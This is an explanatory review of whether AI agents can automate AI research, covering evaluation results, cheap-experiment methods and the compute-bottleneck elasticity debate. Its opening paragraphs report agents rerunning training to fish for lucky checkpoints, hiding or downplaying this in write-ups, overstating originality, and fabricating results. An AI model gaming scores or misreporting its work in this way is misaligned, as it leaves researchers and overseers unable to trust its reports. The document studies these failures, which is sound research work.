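When the agents in InnovationEval failed to make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from lucky scores, much as an autoresearch loop keeps some useless edits that score well by chance. Transcripts show that both agents knew this would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's did not mention its own. Both write-ups also made their methods sound more original than they were. Owen and Bye are unsure how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion.

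Other evaluators had similar trouble with Sol. METR (2026) tried to measure how long a software task Sol could complete, but the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. R&D World reports that METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested, and that OpenAI acknowledges cases of fabricated research results in its documentation.

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), which describes ResearchArena, a test in which agents take a project from first idea to finished paper, also found agents fabricating results. It warns against relying only on the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI tool that grades papers, and also uses reviews that consider the agents' working files. In the shadow evaluations, the same tool recommended accepting early drafts, while the agents' other AI reviewers were much more critical.

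But Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating in their own study. The agents gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them. In five cases, a subagent to which the main agent had delegated work invented or misrepresented results, and the main agent caught the error each time. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tables project with GPT-5.6 Sol, it recorded its hypotheses in advance and honestly reported a negative finding. Sol may have behaved worse in InnovationEval because it had a score to beat there, but one run in each setting is not enough to be sure.

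Checking the agents' work takes a lot of effort even when they are honest. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) report in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that their team spent over a hundred hours analysing the agents' logs. But they wanted to understand why the agents failed, and a manager who only needed to know whether a result was sound could spend less time.

Delegating a project to an agent saves time only if the agent is right often enough. Suppose a researcher could do a project in 40 hours, or check an agent's version in 10. If half of the agent's results are sound, the researcher spends 20 hours checking for each sound result. If one in ten is sound, that rises to 100 hours, which is longer than doing the project alone. Checking also uses experiment compute, since the surest way to tell whether a good score was luck is to train the model again.

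### Whether compute was the limit

People often infer from such failures that the bottleneck is experiment design rather than compute. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* makes this argument after finding that agents' papers scored no better when the agents repeated their projects on H100 chips (4.26 on average) instead of the much slower A6000s (4.51). Kirgis and colleagues reason similarly, because their agents had resources left over and reviewers objected to the choice of experiments and data, not the number of experiments.

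This evidence supports only the conclusion that more compute would have done little for these agents. It does not show how much a better experimenter would gain from it. For example, a team whose experiments all contain the same bug gains nothing from ten times as many chips, but once it fixes the bug, the number of chips may determine how fast it progresses. Compute could therefore limit later agents even if poor experimental design is what limits today's.

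"Design" also covers several different weaknesses. In InnovationEval, giving agents the idea was not enough, which suggests a weakness in implementation or in judging negative results. In the shadow evaluations, the agents implemented their experiments well but chose poor data and gave up too early. Some other failures had little to do with experiments. For example, both papers exceeded the page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without review.

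An agent can also run short of resources by using them badly. In the repeat of the tables project, Sol spent all $3,000 of its model credits in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It used most of the money to try different hypotheses, leaving only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper. Either a larger budget or a better plan would have let it continue.

In other cases, more compute clearly helped. Import AI (2026) reports that an agent from the start-up Intology beat the human baseline on PostTrainBench when it had huge amounts of compute. When the score is fixed, as it is there, an agent can make up for poor choices by running many trials. Kirgis and colleagues also found that letting Opus 4.8 reason at length, which uses compute but not for experiments, produced better literature reviews and clearer writing, although the main faults remained.

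A direct test would vary the experimenter and the budget separately. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) does part of this by having one fixed coding agent run experiments designed by different models and human experts. The best model, Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as compute-efficient as the best human attempts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). This is much stronger evidence that good design can save compute than any agent's failure to use its budget is. However, it applies only to eight fixed research problems with a scored outcome, not to projects where the agent must also decide what would count as a worthwhile result.

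### Small samples, newer models and larger budgets

InnovationEval and the shadow evaluations together cover only three research problems. An agent that could succeed on a third of such problems would still fail all three about 30% of the time. Larger benchmarks have narrower tasks. Each of the 140 tasks in *MLS-Bench* requires an agent to improve one particular component of a machine learning system and show that the improvement carries over to other settings and scales.

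The shadow evaluations also depend on the judgement of a few people. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach to the question. Some members of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge both problems and have released the reviews so others can judge them. Bias alone probably doesn't explain the rejections, because the scores were low and the reviewers identified specific faults.

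Kirgis and colleagues say they could not test Fable 5 because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Anthropic's systems either refused flagged prompts or passed them to the weaker Opus 4.8, and Anthropic's coding tool recorded the switch only in a separate log. If this happened during InnovationEval, the results understate what Fable 5 could do. But Fable 5 did best in Prime Intellect's speedrun, so the restrictions did not block all research of this kind.

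The models are also improving quickly. Kirgis and colleagues' evidence that agents fail to learn from experience is already out of date. They cite a board game at which Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not improve even after 30 attempts with a notepad, but Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Fable 5.2 and two versions of Gemini 4 improved substantially over ten games. In Sherburn's test, the compute efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The shadow evaluations provide little evidence about the newest models, but InnovationEval's later runs suggest that open-ended research was still difficult for models available in autumn 2026.

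AI agents may improve more slowly at choosing research questions than at designing studies. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found that the newest models designed better political science studies than a leading researcher had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. None of the machine learning tests described here measures how well agents choose questions, because each gives the agent its question or goal.

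Finally, InnovationEval's 3,000 GPU-hours is a small budget for an AI company. Even Hugging Face used over 50 times as much on ablations and debugging for SmolLM3. The OpenRSI project is preparing research tasks that take about 5,800 to 20,900 H100-hours per run. OpenAI used over 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU-hours just to search automatically for prompts that defeat GPT-5.6's safeguards. Even if each GPU-hour in InnovationEval equaled three A100 GPU-hours, that search used more than 70 times as much compute. With such budgets, agents could repeat tests that gave doubtful results and try their ideas on larger models, but they would also waste far more compute each time they pursued a false lead.

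## Making AI experiments cheaper, and where scale is unavoidable

Researchers and AI agents can make experiments cheaper by testing ideas on small models, reusing settings from small models on large ones, and stopping unpromising runs early. These shortcuts work only if the option that looks best in a small or unfinished run is also best, or nearly best, in a completed full-size run.

### Small models as stand-ins

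A test model can perform poorly and still be useful, as long as its results put the options in the right order. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) measured how often small models do this for training data. They trained models of 14 sizes on each of 25 data recipes, which are ways of selecting and filtering text. For every pair of recipes, they checked whether the one that did better at a small size also did better at the largest size, 1 billion parameters. Results from models with 150 million parameters picked the better recipe about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

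Each model trained on 100 tokens per parameter, so compute grew with the square of model size, and a 150-million-parameter run used about 2% of the compute of a billion-parameter run. A team could test all 25 recipes at the small size for about half the compute of one large run, then train the best five at the large size. The total compute would equal about 5.5 large runs instead of 25.

The choice of score also matters. *Signal and Noise* (2025) notes that on some benchmarks, only models trained with a lot of compute do better than chance. Magnusson and colleagues partly solved this problem by recording the probability that a small model assigned to the right answer, instead of counting right answers. This raised the share of correct choices between recipes from near chance to about 80% on two programming tests, but did not help on two mathematics tests.

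Training settings can also distort the comparison. Researchers often train every small model with the same settings to be fair, but each data recipe has its own best learning rate, and a developer would tune it before the final run. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* that a slight increase in the learning rate can reverse which of two data sets looks better. They then ranked 23 recipes on small models and on larger models tuned separately for each recipe. The correlation between the two rankings (1 means the same order, 0 means no relation) was below 0.75 when the small models used standard learning rates and above 0.92 when they used much lower ones. At very low learning rates, the result depends mostly on how closely the training text resembles the test text, which changes little with model size. Lowering the learning rate therefore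 makes small experiments more informative without using extra compute.

*Data Mixture Optimization* (2025) found that small models predict a larger model's results better the closer they are to its size, which favours working up through several sizes. *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested seven data recipes from a search with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a 7-billion-parameter model. The top two swapped places with almost equal scores, and the third fell to fifth.

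### Carrying settings to a larger model

A good idea can fail at full size if the learning rate is wrong, and searching for the right rate at that size would take many full-size runs. But the best rate for a small model is usually too high for a large one. Each unit in a layer adds up signals from all the units in the layer before, and training tends to push these signals in the same direction. At the same learning rate, a layer with eight times as many inputs therefore changes its output about eight times as much per step.

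The maximal update parametrisation, or μP, corrects for this. It scales each layer's starting weights and learning rate so that one training step changes the layer's output by a similar amount at any width. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives the rules for several optimisers. For Adam, a very common one, the learning rate of the hidden layers should be inversely proportional to their width. A team can therefore find the best rate at a width of 256 and divide it by eight for a width of 2,048. Most parameters connect one full layer to another, so their number grows roughly with the square of the width. Each trial at the smaller width therefore takes roughly 1/64 as much compute, if depth and training data stay the same.

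*Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) explains why this works by treating models of different sizes as approximations of the same infinitely large model. Two models that are close enough to it behave alike. Similar rules exist for depth. *DistP* (2026) applies the method to training with several separately updated copies of a model, and in its experiments a learning rate of 0.016 stayed close to the best as depth grew from 4 to 64 layers.

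According to research cited in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026), the method works mainly early in training unless developers also adjust weight decay, which steadily pulls parameters towards zero. The method also carries over only settings, so a team still has to find out whether the idea itself works at the larger size.

### Stopping weak runs early

Successive halving saves compute by giving every candidate a little training and continuing only with the best. Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015), in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, applied it to the choice of training settings. Their version drops half of the candidates in each round. In the following example from Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2016), in *Hyperband*, a third survive each round and the total training per survivor triples:

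| Round | Candidates | Training per candidate | Cost of round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 1 unit | 81 |
| 2 | 27 | 3 units | 81 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 units | 81 |
| 4 | 3 | 27 units | 81 |
| 5 | 1 | 81 units | 81 |

The five rounds use 405 units. Training all 81 candidates to the end would use 6,561, about 16 times as many. This assumes that survivors start again from scratch in each round. If they continue from where they stopped, the total falls to 297 units and the ratio rises to 22. But developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, so a complete 3-unit run differs from the first 3 units of an 81-unit run.

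The method can fail when learning curves cross. Suppose one candidate scores 60 after the first unit of training and ends at 70, while another scores 50 and would end at 80. If at least 27 candidates score above 50 in the first round, the method permanently drops the second candidate after 1/81 of its training.

*LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) tested this with standard algorithms for tables of data, using more training data in each round. Successive halving almost always picked the best or second-best algorithm when the algorithms' curves rarely crossed, but did so less often when they crossed frequently. Curves can also cross when training language models. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) found that the loss curves of different optimisers can cross several times while the learning rate falls. For choosing data, however, Magnusson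 and colleagues found that partly trained models were as informative as fully trained smaller ones that had used the same compute. Early stopping is therefore probably safer for comparing data than for comparing optimisers.

Hyperband reduces the risk by running several versions of successive halving, from the one in the table to one that trains just five candidates to the end. In this example, all five versions together take about four times as much training as the first alone. On three image-recognition tasks, Hyperband was more than 20 times as fast as random search. The most aggressive version alone did even better on two of them, so slow starters can't have been a serious problem there.

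A team could also try to predict which slow starters will catch up. Lin, Mayoraz and colleagues (2025), in *Successive Halving with Learning Curve Prediction via Latent Kronecker Gaussian Processes*, found that this was less efficient than giving more resources to the standard method, because the predictor had to learn from complete training runs. They note that using learning curves from existing runs could reduce the need for new ones. An AI company with records of thousands of past runs might therefore benefit more than they did.

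### When a larger run reverses the ranking

The most serious objection to small experiments concerns scale-dependent innovations, whose benefit grows with training compute. Researchers describe how loss falls with compute by a scaling law, often of the form

*L(C) = A/C^α + E*

where C is training compute, E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, and α determines how quickly the rest disappears. To forecast a large run, they fit A, α and E to several small ones and put the larger value of C into the formula.

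Imagine an old method with A = 2 and α = 0.10, and a new one with A = 2.4 and α = 0.12. The new method starts out worse but improves faster:

| Compute | Loss above E, old method | Loss above E, new method | Compute the old method needs to match the new one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.40 | 0.16 times as much |
| 100 | 1.26 | 1.38 | 0.41 times as much |
| 10,000 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 1.02 times as much |
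| 1,000,000 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 2.56 times as much |

A team that tests both methods at 100 units will reject the new one. At a million units, that mistake makes training about two and a half times as expensive.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that most past gains in pretraining efficiency came from innovations whose benefit depends on scale. They compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with the LSTM, an older design. In runs with models of at most 29 million parameters, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. A transformer without several later improvements also needed more compute than one with them, but by a roughly constant factor.

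Extending these trends to the compute of leading models in 2023 gives a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold over the LSTM. Switching to an early transformer accounts for a factor of 352, dividing compute better between model size and training data accounts for another 3.7, and everything else in the estimate accounts for only 2.6. If the estimate is right, much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady flow of new algorithms came from using two innovations at ever larger scales, and that source of progress would end if training compute stopped growing.

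The exact figures are uncertain because they require extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude, according to a 2026 review of software progress in Epoch AI's newsletter. Gundlach and colleagues find that the two innovations still account for most of the gain if the difference between the slopes is 25% larger or smaller. But they acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might scale better, since few people have studied how to train large ones.

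### Forecasting the reversal from small runs

Small experiments can reveal a scale-dependent gain if a team runs them at more than one size. In the example, the new method's loss above E is 20% higher than the old method's at 1 unit, but only 9% higher at 100. If this trend continues, the new method will overtake the old one at about 9,100 units. The four runs behind this forecast use 202 units in total, while testing both methods at 10,000 units would use 20,000.

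The forecast is sensitive to measurement error, though. A 1% error in the new method's measured loss above E at 100 units would move the predicted crossover to about 3,700 units if the measurement is too low, or about 27,000 if it is too high. The team also has to estimate E, which it cannot observe directly.

The transformer's growing advantage is visible in the tiny models that Gundlach and colleagues trained, although they already knew what to look for. But small models helped mislead researchers about how to divide compute between model size and data. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues published a scaling law that recommended too little data for large models, partly because they had fitted it to small ones. Hoffmann and colleagues corrected it in 2022. The 3.7-fold gain is an estimate of the efficiency developers would have lost at 2023 compute levels if they had kept following the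 earlier law.

Some apparent scale dependence may come from poor tuning. Wen and colleagues found that the advantage of newer optimisers such as Muon over the standard AdamW shrank from 1.4-fold at 100 million parameters to 1.1-fold at 1.2 billion. But Qiu and colleagues found an advantage of about 1.4-fold from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters when they scaled the settings correctly, which quickly vanished when they didn't. The two groups also used different amounts of training data, so tuning may not explain the whole disagreement. Loss falls so slowly with compute that a 2% change in loss can correspond to a 40% change in compute, so the difference between 1.4-fold and 1.1-fold is only about 1% of the loss.

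In the best direct test of extrapolation, Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of fitting scaling laws to their small models. None chose data recipes better than ranking models of a single size, given the same compute. Extrapolation should have an advantage when one recipe overtakes another as models get larger. The trend lines often crossed, but real crossings were hard to distinguish from noise.

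Most of these tests also stop at around 1 billion parameters. SmolLM3's final run took nearly 300 times as much computation as the largest models in *DataDecide*, and Kimi K2 has more than 300 times as many parameters as the small model Moonshot used for some of its tests. There is little public evidence on how well small experiments predict results across gaps that large.

### Progress from better data

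Better data is another possible explanation for past progress, besides scale-dependent algorithms. Epoch AI's review estimates that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold. At that rate, training would have become a million times more efficient in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, although the two models' designs are not very different. The review suggests that most of the improvement may have come from better data.

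*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) contrasts Llama 2, trained mostly on ordinary web pages, with Qwen3, trained on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and test-like questions. Part of the gain from synthetic data is an accounting effect, because when a small model learns from text that a larger one wrote, estimates usually leave out the compute that went into the larger model.

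*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) tested the idea by combining model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public data sets from the same years. The largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, or about 11 GPU-hours at the speed of SmolLM3's small tests. At that scale, better data cut the compute needed 12-fold, and better model recipes cut it 3.7-fold. The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, so researchers could have tested them separately.

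If a gain shows up in an 11-GPU-hour run, automated researchers can look for huge numbers of similar gains. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made this point to Patel and Han. He said that many past improvements in data are of a kind that AI systems could find by training on different data sets and comparing the results.

But gains from better data may instead shrink as models get larger. Removing weak text helps a small model a lot because it has little capacity, but a large model can absorb much more text. If strict filtering leaves too little, the large model has to train on the same pages dozens of times, which gives worse results than a larger data set of lower average quality. So a filter that does best in every small test could still be the wrong choice for a full-size model.

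### What only large runs can test

Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Other ideas need a capable model to work at all. According to Epoch AI's review, training on human feedback and training models to reason at length would probably have been a waste of time with GPT-2 but became very important for much larger models. A team that tried reasoning training on several GPT-2-sized models might have found no improvement at any size, and so no trend to extrapolate.

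Patel and Han argue that research on model design has mainly made large runs possible, rather than making small ones more efficient. As models and clusters grow, training can become unstable, memory can run out, and communication between chips can slow the run. Small runs often don't have these problems, so they can't show whether a remedy works. The smallest informative experiment may then be a large run, and a team can save compute mainly by testing fewer remedies at that size or stopping a run as soon as the problem appears.

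## Whether research labour can replace compute

If some experiments have to be large, AI agents cannot do all research with little compute. But they can supply far more research labour (ideas, code and analysis) than people do. How much this labour can speed up progress on a fixed stock of chips depends on how well it can replace compute. Economists have a standard formula for such questions, and both sides of the debate about compute bottlenecks use it.

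### A formula with a ceiling

The constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) model combines two inputs into one output. For AI research, it can take the form

*Y = (aL^ρ + (1 − a)(eC)^ρ)^(1/ρ)*

where Y is the pace of software progress, L is research labour, C is experiment compute and e is experiment efficiency. Each of these equals 1 today. The weight a is labour's share of the effect, so 1% more labour would now raise the pace by a%.

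The number ρ determines how easily one input replaces the other. Economists usually quote the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), instead. If researchers' pay rises by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs will use about σ% more compute per researcher. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

Suppose AI systems supply unlimited labour while e and C stay the same. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows, and only the compute term is left:

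*Y → ((1 − a)(eC)^ρ)^(1/ρ) = (1 − a)^(1/ρ) × eC*

This is the highest pace that any amount of labour can reach. With a = 0.5 and e = C = 1, it is 32 times the present pace at ρ = −0.2 and about 6 times at ρ = −0.4. At ρ = 0 the formula becomes L^a × (eC)^(1−a), which has no ceiling. The table shows the pace for different amounts of labour, again with a = 0.5:

| ρ | Elasticity σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Ceiling |
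|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | None |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

The ceiling limits how fast progress can go but not the total amount of progress possible. A laboratory that reached six times the present pace could maintain it unless new ideas became harder to find.

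### What better experiments add

Because e multiplies C, a tenfold gain in experiment efficiency has the same effect as ten times as many chips. It raises the ceiling on the pace of progress tenfold, from 32 to 320 or from 5.7 to 57, depending on ρ. Extra labour cannot raise the ceiling. At ρ = −0.4, going from a thousand to a million times the present labour raises the pace only from 4.9 to 5.6, while a tenfold gain in e at a thousand times the labour raises it to 39. More efficient experiments might therefore speed up progress even if a compute bottleneck prevents additional researchers from doing so.

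But experiment efficiency may also have a limit, because better design cannot save compute on every experiment. If e can at most double, the two ceilings rise only to 64 and 11. If the best model's 2.3-fold advantage over people in Sherburn's test held for all experiments, the ceilings would be 74 and 13.

Better algorithms could keep raising e for longer. When an algorithm halves the compute needed to train a model of a given capability, researchers can also test ideas on such models with half the compute. Forethought noted in an earlier report that past algorithmic improvements made experiments more efficient. However, this gain disappears if a useful test has to use a fixed fraction of the compute of the largest training run, because on a fixed stock of chips such a test would take as much compute as before.

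Better experiment design could also be counted twice. A company that hires more researchers can spend more time choosing and designing experiments, so an estimate of ρ from its behaviour would already include that benefit. Multiplying the resulting ceiling by a separate gain from better design would then exaggerate the total. To avoid this, e should include only gains that don't come from adding labour, such as those from a model with better judgement that does the same amount of work.

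Alternatively, the formula could let e depend on labour. Suppose e = L^0.1, so that doubling the labour makes experiments 7% more efficient. A thousandfold increase in labour then doubles e, and a millionfold increase quadruples it. The pace no longer has a ceiling, although it rises very slowly. Near today's staffing, 1% more labour would raise the pace by 0.55% instead of 0.50%. That difference would be hard to detect in existing data, even though it determines whether there is a ceiling.

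### The bottleneck argument

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that a shortage of compute would probably stop a software intelligence explosion. The essay gives an explosion about even odds if researchers' effort were the only input. But research also needs data from experiments, and if effort and experiments are complements, progress can accelerate only until compute for experiments runs short. Companies would then need more chips, which take physical work throughout the supply chain to produce.

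As evidence, the essay points out that, of the software fields it considers, AI has had the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest progress, each at three- to fourfold a year. This suggests that compute matters but, as Epoch AI acknowledges, doesn't show how far labour could replace it. The essay also notes that software libraries, laboratory equipment and AI coding tools have automated parts of research without causing an explosion. That is better evidence about whether one research task can replace another than about whether labour can replace compute.

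The essay takes its key number, an elasticity of 0.7 between labour and capital, from Oberfield and Raval's 2014 estimate for American manufacturing. According to Epoch AI, an elasticity this low would make an explosion fizzle out before efficiency had improved tenfold, but the essay does not derive the tenfold figure. In the CES formula with equal weights, an elasticity of 0.7 corresponds to ρ = −0.43 and a ceiling of about five times the present pace.

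Epoch AI calls this evidence low-quality and does not rule out an elasticity of 1 or more in AI research. It still considers a software intelligence explosion unlikely by default.

### Davidson's reply

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, responded in a rough research note, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0 in AI research, so compute probably wouldn't slow an intelligence explosion until its later stages.

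One of his objections is that manufacturing estimates measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. He cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. Their median answer was six times. If they are right, better researchers alone could exceed the ceiling that the manufacturing estimate implies. But this is weak evidence, because it rests on eight people's guesses about a hypothetical company.

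Davidson also notes that estimates over longer periods tend to find higher elasticities. One explanation is that firms need time to invent production methods that suit a new mix of labour and capital. Factories may take years or decades to adapt, but he expects fast-thinking AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks. In principle, unlimited AI researchers could replace experiments entirely by doing the calculations of a training run in their heads, though he doesn't expect this to happen in practice. It would not save compute anyway, because running the AI researchers would take far more chips than the training run.

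Davidson's strongest argument is that the number of experiments limits research, and better algorithms let a laboratory run more of them on the same chips. A sceptic could answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs matter. Davidson replies that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute for ten years, so the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than before, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed.

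Two points weaken this reply. Leading companies could maintain their own number of near-frontier experiments by buying a larger share of the world's chips. And if much of the measured progress came from innovations that help more at larger scale, the growth of training runs could have hidden a slowdown in discovery.

Davidson bases his range for ρ largely on how fast he thinks research could go with unlimited researchers. He finds a maximum below 10 times the present pace implausible, and one below 30 times somewhat implausible, because those researchers could run smaller tests, stop bad ones early, design better ones and optimise all of the software. His range therefore already includes the gains from better experimental design, and multiplying the maximum it implies by those gains would count them twice.

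He adds that an explosion may need only one route that avoids large experiments, such as better software around existing models. Overall, he gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) could rise 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. He says that values of ρ between −0.2 and 0 give similar results until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. But the formula's results already differ threefold when labour has grown a thousandfold, with a pace of 10 at ρ = −0.2 and 32 at ρ = 0.

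Researchers at AI companies expect compute to matter. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) asked five of them to imagine replacing each employee with 30 digital copies that think 30 times as fast, which is 900 times the labour. It concludes that compute for experiments would probably be a bottleneck. With that much labour, the formula gives 30 times the current pace at ρ = 0, 10 times at ρ = −0.2 and 5 times at ρ = −0.4. All three are far below 900, so the interviews don't show which value of ρ is right.

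### The weight on labour

Davidson sets the weight a to 0.5 and treats it as less important than ρ, but the ceiling is very sensitive to a. In a company that divides its research budget efficiently, a equals the share that goes to labour. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates that compute takes about two-thirds of research spending, which makes a about one-third. The ceiling then falls from 32 to 7.6 at ρ = −0.2, and from 5.7 to 2.8 at ρ = −0.4.

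Lowering labour's weight, a, from one-half to one-third matters even when there is no ceiling. At ρ = 0, doubling labour then raises the pace by 26% rather than 41%. The lower weight also strengthens the argument that low values of ρ are implausible, because someone who is confident that the ceiling is at least 30 must now believe that ρ is above about −0.12.

### Opposite answers from the same companies

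In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute using data from AI companies instead of factories. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, covering staff numbers, wages, the price of compute and the amount used. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period. If companies could easily replace researchers with compute, compute's share of their spending would have risen, and if they needed both in fixed proportions, it would have fallen.

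The companies shifted towards compute. Whitfill and Wu compared compute per employee with the ratio of wages to compute prices and estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58. If that is right, labour is a good substitute for compute, and a limited supply of compute would not put a ceiling on research progress.

They then assumed that research requires near-frontier experiments, which became more expensive as the largest models grew, even though each unit of compute became cheaper. When they accounted for this by including training compute, they estimated an elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, companies need labour and near-frontier experiments in fixed proportions, so more labour alone would not speed up progress.

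They repeated both calculations in several ways:

| Version | Labour and compute | Labour and near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for bias | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results of their robustness checks as qualitatively similar, which is true of the last column but not the middle one. The middle column's estimated elasticity is 0.89, and a value below 1 would make labour and compute complements. With equal weights on the two, adding labour alone could raise research output at most about 325-fold. The estimate's standard error is about 0.1, so the data can't rule out an elasticity of 1, which would mean no ceiling.

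The data have serious weaknesses, most of which Whitfill and Wu acknowledge. They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company in every year spent a third as much on it as on training, the ratio a press report gave for OpenAI in 2024. If that ratio is wrong by the same factor throughout, it would do little harm, but if the error varies, it could bias both estimates.

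The problem is worse for near-frontier experiments, because a constant ratio means a company could always run the same number of them. The constant ratio also puts training compute on both sides of the second calculation, which may explain much of its almost perfect fit.

The staff numbers include people who do no research, some of the wages come from job advertisements, and the mix of chips each company used is partly guesswork. With only four companies, the effect of prices is also hard to separate from other trends of the period. The method assumes that all researchers are equally skilled, so it doesn't measure the effect of the smarter researchers in Davidson's argument.

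Whitfill and Wu are unsure which version is correct. The first has better data, but if it were correct, adding training compute should not have changed the result. Chan and colleagues also call the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed, because nobody knows whether experiments have to grow with the largest training runs.

### Experiment efficiency in each case

Experiment efficiency matters most if the pessimistic estimate is right. This table shows the pace with a thousand times the present labour, before and after a tenfold gain in e. It uses equal weights and counts only near-frontier experiments in the first row:

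| Elasticity | Pace at e = 1 | Pace at e = 10 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 10-fold |
| 0.71 | 4.9 | 39 | 8-fold |
| 0.83 | 10 | 60 | 6-fold |
| 1 | 32 | 100 | 3-fold |
| 2.58 | 330 | 355 | 7% |

If research labour can easily replace compute, abundant AI researchers can speed up progress without much more efficient experiments. If it cannot replace compute at all, progress on the same chips can speed up only if experiments become more efficient.

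Whitfill and Wu's model can represent this improvement through x, the number of useful experiments that fit into the compute of one frontier run. If researchers can extrapolate reliably from runs a thousandth of that size, x is 1,000. Their analysis treats x as constant, which would be correct if AI systems were no better than people at learning from small runs. Agents that raised x tenfold would lift the ceiling tenfold, but x could rise only until experiments reached the smallest size that still predicts the results of large runs.

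### From small changes to vast ones

Every estimate of the elasticity comes from conditions very unlike an intelligence explosion. Davidson notes that the ratio of labour to capital often varies only about twofold in the data behind such estimates. With equal weights on labour and compute, doubling labour alone raises the pace of research to 1.41 times its original level if ρ = 0 and 1.38 times if ρ = −0.4. Economists would need extremely precise data to tell these apart. With a thousand times the labour, however, the pace rises to 32 times its original level if ρ = 0 and only 4.9 times if ρ = −0.4.

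The elasticity could also change as labour grows. Economists assume it is constant partly because this simplifies the mathematics, and nobody has tested the assumption over several orders of magnitude. These problems make the manufacturing estimate less reliable, but they don't show that the true value is close to 1.

Several models of AI-driven growth use similar elasticities, but their agreement adds little evidence about research labour and compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, reports that such models typically assume an elasticity of 0.5 to 0.67 between tasks, based on estimates for labour and capital in the wider economy. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) cites a later estimate of 0.5 to 0.7 by Oberfield and Raval and warns that it concerns traditional capital, not AI.

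Besides compute, tasks that only people can do could limit what AI labour achieves. Tadepalli models this limit and leaves out experiment compute. At an elasticity of 0.61, even unlimited AI labour raises research capacity at most sixfold if AI systems can do half of all research tasks, and at most about 370-fold if they can do 90%.

Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* also points out that a second research team may repeat the first one's work, which adds almost nothing. If 900 times the labour were only as useful as 30 times, the pace at ρ = −0.2 would be 4 instead of 10.

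Experiments could provide better evidence than past spending does. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers random compute budgets and measuring how much they innovate. Cunningham and colleagues propose varying both labour and compute at random, and using AI labour to make the trial cheaper. They also suggest asking research managers in a survey how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

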